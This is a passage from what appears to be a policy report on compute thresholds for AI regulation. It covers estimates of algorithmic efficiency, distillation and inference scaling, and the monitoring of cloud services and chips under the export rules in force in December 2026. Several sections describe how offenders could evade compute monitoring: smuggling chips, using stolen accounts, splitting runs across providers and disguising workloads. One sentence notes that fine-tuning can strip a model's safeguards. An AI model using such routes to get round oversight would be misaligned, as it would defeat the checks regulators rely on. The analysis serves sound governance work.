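How long a threshold lasts depends on how quickly the compute needed for a fixed ability falls. The standard estimate, from Ho et al. (2024), is that it falls about threefold a year. This estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and includes only pre-training, the main training run before later refinement.

A newer estimate tries to solve the problem that tests soon become too easy to compare old models with new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 results to place 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50% on it. They then related ability to training compute:

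ability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods and data. If b rises in a year by as much as a tenfold increase in compute would have added, efficiency has improved tenfold. The main result is a sixfold improvement a year, with a range from 2 to 50. The range is wide mainly because the estimate of k comes from only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families.

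*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) uses a simpler method. Scher, who also led the work on MIRI's draft treaty, took a series of test scores and, for each one, found the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. A line through those models shows how fast the compute needed for that score fell. The median fall across the scores is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

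Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Ho, compares these results and adds a personal best guess that includes later refinement:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, direct comparison of models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
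| Scher, median and weighted average | 16-fold and 60-fold | 2 to 30,000 for single score levels |
| Ho's best guess in the essay | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Scher measures catch-up progress, meaning how quickly anyone can reproduce an existing ability by any means, including learning from a larger model's outputs. Ho and colleagues want to isolate the effect of compute in the final training run, so their main method excludes models they know learned from a larger model's outputs. Progress at the frontier, where there is no better model to learn from, is probably slower than catch-up progress.

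Catch-up progress is more useful than the other measure to a regulator trying to predict when a dangerous ability will drop below a threshold, but it is also less certain. One of Scher's trend lines begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used an unusually large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score level with much less about a week later, too soon for improved methods to account for the whole difference. A critic argued that models like Grok 3 drove the result. When Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Newer models may also do well partly because developers trained them with the tests in mind.

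The trend lines that cover more than two years show falls of about 9- to 16-fold a year. Several of the others cover less than nine months, including the steepest, which shows a fall of nearly 30,000-fold a year. This is a reason to take a 16-fold yearly fall more seriously than a 60-fold one over longer periods, though the long trend lines all start with GPT-4 and are based on only six to eight models each.

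The causes of these gains are also uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes, the move to the transformer design and a better balance between a model's size and its training data. Both save more compute in larger training runs. According to Epoch AI's essay, the study found that a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the pattern holds, people with little compute benefit less from new methods than the headline rates imply, and the access effect is slower for them. But the largest experiments used only 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the conclusions about modern models depend on extrapolating to 10²³.

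Better training data could matter more than either change. Companies now filter their data heavily and pay for material aimed at particular tasks. A small developer can benefit if someone publishes that data or a model trained on it.

### What this does to a fixed threshold

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The time until it takes less depends on the rate:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
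|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 to 14 months |

The compute needed to train a model with this ability would thus fall below the European Union's threshold in seven months to two years, and to the cap in MIRI's draft treaty in one to about four years. After that, the threshold would still cover new and more capable models, but not every model with the original ability.

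The number of people who can afford the training grows faster still. At the rental price Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $70 million. After two years of threefold efficiency gains a year and falling chip prices, training a model to the same ability would cost about $3.9 million. With 60-fold gains a year, it would cost less than $10,000. The second figure mainly shows how much the result depends on the assumed rate, since nobody has shown that 60-fold gains can continue for two years at one level of ability.

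Cheaper chips let more developers train models above a threshold, but they don't by themselves bring a capability below it, because the threshold is measured in operations rather than dollars. A government that leaves its threshold unchanged may cover more companies each year but fewer of the dangerous models.

A government also could not safely schedule reductions in the threshold in advance. Using the range in Ho's essay, in which efficiency improves by a factor of 2 to 50 each year, the right threshold after two years could be anywhere from 4 to 2,500 times lower. Regulators would have to measure progress as it happened, for instance by checking how little compute recent models needed to reach a given test score. Even then, they would learn about a more efficient method only after someone had used it.

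### Smaller models

The number of parameters a model needs to reach a given score has also fallen. Puri collected results for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and averaged each model's scores on six tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. For each date, Puri took the models that had passed a given average and found the size that a quarter of them were below. For an average of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

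These figures cover the lower end of what models can do, since the best average on the leaderboard was only 52%. They don't show that frontier abilities are moving into smaller models equally fast. Puri also acknowledges that developers can tune a model to do well on such tests without making it more useful.

A smaller model does not necessarily take less compute to train, since its developer may use more data. Size more directly affects who can run the model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes of memory, which takes at least two H100s. One with 7 billion needs 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good home computer. The trend toward smaller models therefore weakens the case for relying on limits to inference compute more than the case for training thresholds.

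### Capability that the training count misses

Besides general progress, a developer can gain capability from computation that someone else has already done or that happens after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four such techniques identified by Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging a trained model and continuing from there, and running a model for longer than usual. A developer can use any of these techniques without hiding anything.

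Fine-tuning can improve a model a lot with very little compute. Epoch AI's essay cites estimates that a single improvement after the main training run usually helps as much as increasing training compute 5 to 30 times. If a developer fine-tunes a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and achieves a gain equivalent to ten times the training compute, the result performs like a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is three times the European threshold, but the compute actually used remains well below it.

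In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its parent's performance with 3% of the training compute. At the same ratio, a developer could copy most of the ability of a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, so the ratio may not hold for a frontier model. As the first chapter explained, the European Commission's guidelines let the developer exclude the parent's compute.

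Newer evidence is mixed on how much compute distillation saves. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) tested distilled models, which had learned from a larger model's worked reasoning. They did well against ordinary models of the same size, but no better than ordinary models trained with the same amount of compute. On general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model needed a fifth of the training compute of a distilled 3-billion-parameter one to reach similar accuracy. Part of the apparent saving when models are compared by size therefore comes from extra training. The result covers only fairly small models and one kind of distillation, so it doesn't rule out large savings elsewhere.

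Distillation also cannot happen until someone has trained the larger model, so it shortens the warning period but does not remove it. The larger model's developer keeps some control, because it can watch for customers who collect outputs in bulk as long as it offers the model only through an online service and does not publish the parameters.

### Running a model for longer

A developer or user can also leave the model unchanged and spend more compute on each answer. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reports that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times more inference. At the lower end of the range, the same increase would make it perform like a model trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still above the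 European threshold.

The gains from using more inference compute often stop after a hundredfold or thousandfold increase, and going further takes considerable research. But the limit has been rising. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute on a task than o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

Whether an offender can get enough compute for longer inference depends on how many answers the offence requires. For a model the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, a 1,000-token answer with 10,000 times the usual compute would take one H100 about 41 minutes at 40% utilisation, leaving aside the chips needed to hold the model. That is trivial for someone with one important question about a weapon, but a scammer who wanted 100,000 such answers would need 100 chips for about four weeks. Ord therefore expects longer inference to make stolen and open-weight models less useful for large-scale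 work, but to increase the risk from people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as learning how to obtain a chemical or biological weapon.

Longer inference helps most on tasks where the model can check its answer or work through many steps, as in mathematics and programming. Cyberattacks allow both to a greater degree than persuasion does, because no program can quickly confirm that an argument will work on a particular person.

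Existing laws don't deal with this directly. *Beyond Training* finds that every threshold now in use depends on training compute and that none imposes a duty based on inference. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure, in which the weights a and b would reflect how much each kind of compute contributes:

capability index = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

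This would rank models more accurately if the weights were right, but nobody knows the inference figure before release. Ord suggests a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models that developers have refined to reason at length. It could apply before release, though it would blur the clear boundary that makes a training threshold easy to use. The code of practice for the EU AI Act already requires developers to allow for inference when they assess a model, but only if the model is covered.

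Counting training compute works better for inference that takes place during training. A developer can let a model think for a long time, train a new model to give equally good answers quickly, and repeat the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved this way through 29 million games against itself. Within three days, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Nobody has shown that the method works as well for language models. Ord notes that European rules count such computation as training, but argues that they require oversight only once a company puts the model on the market. Until then, the company could use a much stronger model internally without outsiders knowing.

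### After the parameters are public

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, later users need to do little or no training, so a training threshold covers almost none of their activity. The threshold can still require tests before release, and the results might persuade the developer, or allow the authority, to keep the model closed. It has no direct effect on users after release, and Pilz and colleagues describe the resulting spread of the model's abilities as immediate and irreversible.

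Open release also spreads capabilities much faster than the access effect does. With threefold yearly gains, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would have to wait more than four years to train an equivalent model, but a user may wait only months for someone else to publish one. DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months of its announcement, reportedly with less training compute, and published the parameters of its R1 model. In the cyber tests described earlier, open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. The warning period therefore depends more on when a well-funded company decides to release a capable enough model than on what an offender could train.

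### Lower the threshold, raise it or replace it

Barnett concludes that the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient, and that monitoring would have to extend to smaller clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that if efficiency triples each year, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need about 1,000 in 2024.

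The threshold can't keep falling indefinitely. If efficiency tripled every year, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to 3.7 × 10²³ after three years. If it rose 60-fold every year, the threshold would fall to about 5 × 10¹⁹, below the training compute of RFdiffusion, the small protein-design model discussed earlier, and the rule would cover a vast amount of ordinary research. The draft treaty tries to slow the decline by restricting research, but limits on compute alone would probably not achieve this. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements used in two leading models and found that half could have been developed even if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. Those improvements may not account for half of the gains, but a small laboratory can evidently contribute a good deal.

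Others would instead raise the threshold as the frontier advances. Pilz and colleagues favour concentrating oversight on the largest developers because those developers are likely to find new dangers first, and Belfield would raise his threshold over time so that it still affected only those companies. Hooker's proposal to audit the top 5 to 10% of each year's models would have a similar effect.

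No single threshold could both keep pace with the compute used for notable models and follow a fixed ability, and one left at 10²⁵ FLOP would do neither well. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the compute behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. A threshold that started at 10²⁵ FLOP and rose at that rate would reach 1.7 × 10²⁶ after two years. One that fell threefold a year to follow a fixed ability would be at 1.1 × 10²⁴, about 150 times lower.

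Other proposals would rely on something besides training compute. Ord discusses thresholds based on what a model can do with plenty of inference compute, and notes that the European Union could adopt them under its existing law while California could not. He also sees some merit in regulating companies as a whole, an approach that Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan described in 2025. This would cover models used only internally, but it would miss a small developer with a dangerous specialised model unless the law had another way to identify that developer. Ord does not think compute thresholds must be dropped, because the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training compute, and they benefit from longer inference too. *Beyond Training* would likewise keep the threshold as a first check on new models and use other rules for what happens after training.

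The choice of threshold depends on whether a harm requires a fixed level of ability or an advantage over the defender. A model that can guide a novice through the laboratory stages of a biological attack remains dangerous even after better models appear, unless defences improve. As training such a model takes less compute, the threshold would have to fall to keep covering it, and more harmless projects would exceed the threshold every year. Checks on DNA and materials don't have this problem.

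To attack a well-defended company, an attacker often needs to find a flaw before the defender does. A model that was exceptional last year may be of little use to the attacker once the defender has used a better one to repair its systems. A threshold that follows the frontier suits this threat fairly well, because the authority can use it to identify which models could give defenders their next head start. It doesn't protect an organisation that never installs the repairs, since an old, cheap model is still good enough to attack it.

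Models far below any current threshold are already good enough for scams and propaganda, so lowering the threshold now would be too late to keep them from offenders. Surveillance depends mainly on how much an agency can read, and more efficient models reduce the compute needed for that inference. If a model a tenth of the size could do the same work, reading the messages of 1.4 billion people would take about 4,000 chips instead of the 40,000 in the earlier example, without any change in training thresholds.

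## Whether the use of chips and cloud services can be monitored and refused

A training threshold does not restrict a model that someone has already published, but anyone who uses that model still needs a chip to run it. If the chip's owner or maker could recognise and refuse harmful users, the model's age and the compute used to train it would not matter. Governments could try this through cloud companies, devices built into chips, or export rules. These controls work much better on organisations that need thousands of chips than on people who need one.

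### How a customer check would work

Many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using these companies as intermediaries between developers and the state. They would protect their data centres, record how much compute each customer used, verify what customers told them and cut off those who broke the rules.

A check would begin when a customer asked for enough hardware to train a frontier model. The provider would verify the customer's identity and, in riskier cases, find out who ultimately owned the business. The customer would declare what the chips were for. While the job ran, software would compare its behaviour with the declaration, and staff would investigate if the comparison was inconclusive.

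In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) advised the US Commerce Department to use such checks because a cloud company, unlike a chip exporter, can cut a customer off later. The checks would apply only above a high compute threshold. They proposed refusing service to named organisations of concern but not to other customers in the same countries, because a general ban might push customers towards foreign competitors.

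A high threshold spares most lawful customers, but it also misses most of the misuse described so far, because a fraudster or a novice seeking biological advice doesn't rent enough chips to reach it. Heim and Egan propose that cloud companies report regional totals for use below the threshold every six months. These totals could reveal a large shift in demand, but not an individual offender.

### What the provider can see

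Heim and colleagues sort the available information by how much of it providers already collect and how easily a customer could falsify it:

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet address | Yes | Much of it |
| Type of chips and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly |
| Power use and traffic between computers | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, at a likely cost in speed |
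| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, at a likely cost in speed |
| The job's code, data and settings | No, by design | Providers don't normally look |

A provider can use the billing records to calculate the most computation a customer could have done. For example, 1,000 H100s rented for 30 days could perform only about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, even at the peak speed given earlier. So even without knowing what the job was, the provider can tell that the customer did not train a model above the European Union's threshold on those chips that month.

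Telling training from inference takes more information. In 2024 a frontier training run typically kept tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, and the chips exchanged data in regular patterns with little traffic to the internet. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and found that they often collect such data to improve their services. In one line of research, software trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy.

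That figure comes from favourable conditions. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware set-ups, and Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who try to disguise their work. Even 95% accuracy may be too low. If a provider ran 10,000 jobs, ten of them undeclared training runs, software that was wrong 5% of the time would flag nine or ten of those runs and about 500 harmless jobs, so only about one flag in fifty would be correct. Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart, because reinforcement learning mixes training with large amounts of inference.

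A provider cannot use these records to tell harmful work from lawful work, such as an attack from an authorised security test. It would need to see the code or data, or know that the target had agreed to the test.

Confidential computing might eventually let customers prove some facts about a job without revealing the rest. The chip runs the job in a sealed area and signs a statement about what it ran. According to Ansari, current versions on AI chips don't work across several chips, so they can't verify a frontier training run. The sealed area can also hide a job from the cloud company, which would help an offender unless the company required proof of what it was running.

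### Controls built into the chips

A chip could also enforce rules after its owner had installed it in a private data centre. Ansari rated 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-point scale. The top rating means that working systems or functional prototypes exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research, those that need research have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The ratings of some of the mechanisms are:

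| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Deployable now |
| Physical inspection of data centres | Deployable now |
| Classifying workloads | Deployable now with cooperative customers, near-term against evasion |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term |
| Checking a chip's location by software | Near-term |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research |
| Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Needs research |
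| Off-switches built into the chip | Needs research |
| Limits on connections between chips, built into the chips | Speculative |

Software can check a chip's location by timing how long the chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. Since no signal travels faster than light:

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it must be less than about 1,500 kilometres away, and it is usually much closer because real networks are slower than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The method can help detect a smuggled chip, but it can't show who is using a chip remotely from another country.

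Securely counting a chip's operations is further off. H100s already have counters for this, but they are meant for finding faults, and the chip's owner can interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a secure version and another four years before enough chips had it, or five and a half to eight years in total. Older chips without it would still be in use.

Ansari argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. For companies and criminal groups, tampering only has to cost more than compliance. For states, it has to leave traces that an inspector can find. Even a well-equipped state laboratory could not plausibly alter thousands of chips one by one. That is reassuring about large training runs, which need thousands of chips, but much less so about misuse that needs only a handful.

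### The rules in December 2026

American rules have an unusually wide reach because American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips. They stood as follows on 4 December 2026:

| Measure | Status | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on advanced chips | In force | Sellers need licences for many countries and for Chinese companies anywhere |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access | In force since 19 November | Extends licensing to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale |
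| Identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies | Proposed in early 2024 to carry out an executive order since revoked | Cloud companies would verify who foreign customers are |
| Chip Security Act | In the agreed defence bill, not yet law | Exported chips would need a way to verify that nobody had diverted them |
| AI Overwatch Act | In the agreed defence bill, not yet law | Would bar sales of newer chips to China for at least 18 months |
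| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House but not the Senate | Would restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad |
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June | Cloud companies could report suspected misuse voluntarily |

Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that before November, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China or another restricted country. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, the Trump administration alleged that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had done so in East Asia.

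Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to supply chips to any data centre they know will give such companies more than a set amount of computing capacity. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate that the limit is about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Exporters are expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers' ownership. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule also requires licences for all chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American-owned buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

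This customer check is legally binding, but it covers who owns the customer and reveals little about what the customer intends to do. The limit also suits large training runs better than misuse. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take about a year to train a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whereas the campaign against 10,000 networks in the earlier example needed at most 280 chips for a month. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, which spares many lawful users, but a data centre that doesn't read its customers' code would have to rely largely on their word that they qualify.

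The Chip Security Act, a bill aimed at smuggling, would require chipmakers to track advanced chips and tell the government if they suspected that a prohibited user had obtained them (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). The version a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and would accept periodic inspections instead of electronic tracking. Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, a precaution nuclear inspectors also take.

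The industry has said different things in public and in private about whether tracking would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). At the end of November Nvidia announced that it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can report where its chips are (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). This makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, although software that works with willing customers may not withstand tampering.

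Eastland reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security and AI Overwatch Acts to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) adds that the White House contributed provisions on overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act. The Cloud Security Act would be milder. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the reports under it as voluntary.

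These measures mainly affect companies and, through them, states that want large numbers of new chips. They barely affect individuals. The 2024 proposal on identity checks concerned only foreign customers, so it would not cover an American fraudster renting one American chip. No other measure in the table would either. Heim and colleagues suggested extending such checks to domestic customers, but only those who use compute on the scale of frontier AI.

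### Ways around the rules

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with illegally transferring servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a Russian state outlet's report drawing on NBC. At the price given earlier, $500,000 for 16 H100s, that sum would buy about 80,000 H100s. Belfield remarked in 2024 that most assessments considered diversion relatively small. The charges cast some doubt on those assessments, although they are allegations and cover other equipment too. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* also mentions a recent discovery of restricted Nvidia chips in a data centre used by China Telecom.

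Even when an export rule is well enforced, lawful owners still have chips, and offenders can use those chips through stolen accounts. The chapter on cyberattacks describes attackers who used stolen credentials for AI services. They would have looked like genuine customers to the provider. Identity checks at sign-up don't prevent this, so the provider would have to notice a change in how the account was used.

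A customer can also divide work among several suppliers. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that the training run for the language model BLOOM, at 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, could in theory appear as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP. Heim and Egan suggest a cryptographic method that would let cloud companies learn only whether a customer close to the threshold was also a large customer elsewhere, but it would work only among companies that took part.

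Developers can also train a single model across distant sites. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents, according to earlier research that Ansari cites, though it is unclear whether this method can scale to frontier models. Inference is easier to spread out, because each copy of a finished model can run on its own. Ansari also reports the critic Mueller's view that AI compute is simply distributed computing, so governing it would take unrealistic control over computers in general. This is close to right for small models, which run on home computers that none of these rules cover, but it goes too far for the largest training runs, which can still be distinguished from other computing.

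### An audit of how AI companies use their chips

An AI company that uses its own chips has no cloud provider to check it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (17 November 2026) proposed that AI companies log all their compute by purpose and publish a summary every two weeks, to help verify a slowdown in AI development. In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues had described such a slowdown in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* as moving resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They were unsure whether the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh its drawbacks.

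Each entry in the log would give the type of chip, the hours used and the person or account responsible. Entries for research would also record the code and data. Entries for customers would record the model, the number of tokens and the text of the exchange, unless the customer had an agreement that the company keep no data. The company would then convert the hours on different chips to a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to separate work that makes AI more capable from everything else. An outside auditor would check the result.

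In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that is slowing down uses 20% of its compute to improve its models and 51% to serve customers, while one that is not slowing down uses 66% to improve its models. They concede that their basic method would not withstand a company with strong reasons to cheat, which might use unlogged chips or label capability research as something else. They argue that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%, but this is an estimate, and nobody has yet run such a system.

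The public figures would show almost nothing about misuse by customers. A scam operation and a hospital would both be counted under "serving customers". Misuse would also take up very little of the company's compute. For a company with a million H100s at 40% utilisation, the attack on 10,000 networks would use about 0.015% of two weeks' compute, or about 1/400 of the 6% error. The disclosure would show how much compute the company used for software that looks for misuse, 4% in one example, but not how much misuse the software missed.

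The internal log could be more useful, because after an attack investigators could find out which account had used which model, when, and often what the user had asked. This would help them identify the offender and prevent another attack, but usually too late to help the first victims. It would not work for companies that kept no such log, or for people running open-weight models at home.

### Privacy, cost and lawful users

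Heim and Egan say that cloud controls based on billing data do not require sacrificing privacy, because providers already collect the data. This is fair for chip-hours, but giving the government a provider's billing records changes who can use them, and information about a firm's computing can reveal its commercial plans. Heim and colleagues would therefore give regulators general figures on request and keep detailed records confidential unless an investigation or court case required them. Smaller customers could be exempt, and spot checks could replace continuous monitoring for less risky work.

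Those safeguards depend on the government respecting them. Ansari points out that oppressive officials could misuse chip registries, and that incumbent companies could use central control over compute to keep out competitors. If the misuse is state surveillance, a new record of who computes what could give the offending government another source of information.

Remote off-switches raise another objection because they would let the United States disable equipment that other countries depend on. Some designers would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip. No one has worked out such an arrangement in detail, so Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative.

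These controls burden some companies more than others. A network for checking chip locations would be cheap by the industry's standards, but exporters must now also investigate their customers' customers. Holland & Knight warns that the November rule immediately disrupts chip designers in countries such as Israel unless they already have approval. Supporters of tracking reply that better verification could speed up export approvals and open new markets. Sputnik attributes this argument to three companies that develop location technology and would therefore profit from the requirement.

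These burdens seem modest for very large customers compared with what they spend on chips. Extending these checks to everyone who rents a single chip would affect students, small businesses and researchers, and still would not show the provider what they were doing.

### When the model provider does the monitoring

A company that offers a model online can see the requests and answers, which a chip or cloud company can't. It can therefore refuse a harmful request as it arrives, however little compute the answer would take.

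Ansari's later study, *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways to govern inference, including monitoring, verification and enforcement. The technology behind 15 of them is already in commercial use. The ratings cover only whether the technology is available, not whether the controls are effective. A second rater agreed on five of the seven mechanisms Ansari chose for checking and rated the other two one step more cautiously.

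How well the mechanisms work depends on who is trying to evade them. Many work when the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Someone who fine-tunes a model can remove its internal safeguards, though a platform's external checks may still work. The study treats consumer hardware as a gap in coverage because no provider is there to apply the controls.

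Identity checks are also harder for a model provider to apply than for a cloud company. A large training run has one identifiable customer for weeks, but the provider receives a huge number of small requests, many of them from software. Automatic filters can limit the intrusion on privacy if staff look only at flagged exchanges, and a provider can scan a request without storing it. However, if the provider agrees to keep no data, investigators will have less evidence.

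Monitoring of this kind controls access to a model and has little to do with the quantity of compute. The provider can refuse customers because it holds the parameters and runs the model for them, and it could still do so if chips were free. Heim and colleagues likewise exclude services that offer ready-made models from what they call compute providers.

Compute matters indirectly, because an offender without enough chips to run a strong model privately has to use a provider's service, and the provider may recognise the request as misuse. This effect is weaker once good open-weight models exist. A cloud company could detect some misuse of these models by inspecting the models and requests on its machines, but it would then be doing the model provider's job, with the same intrusion on privacy.
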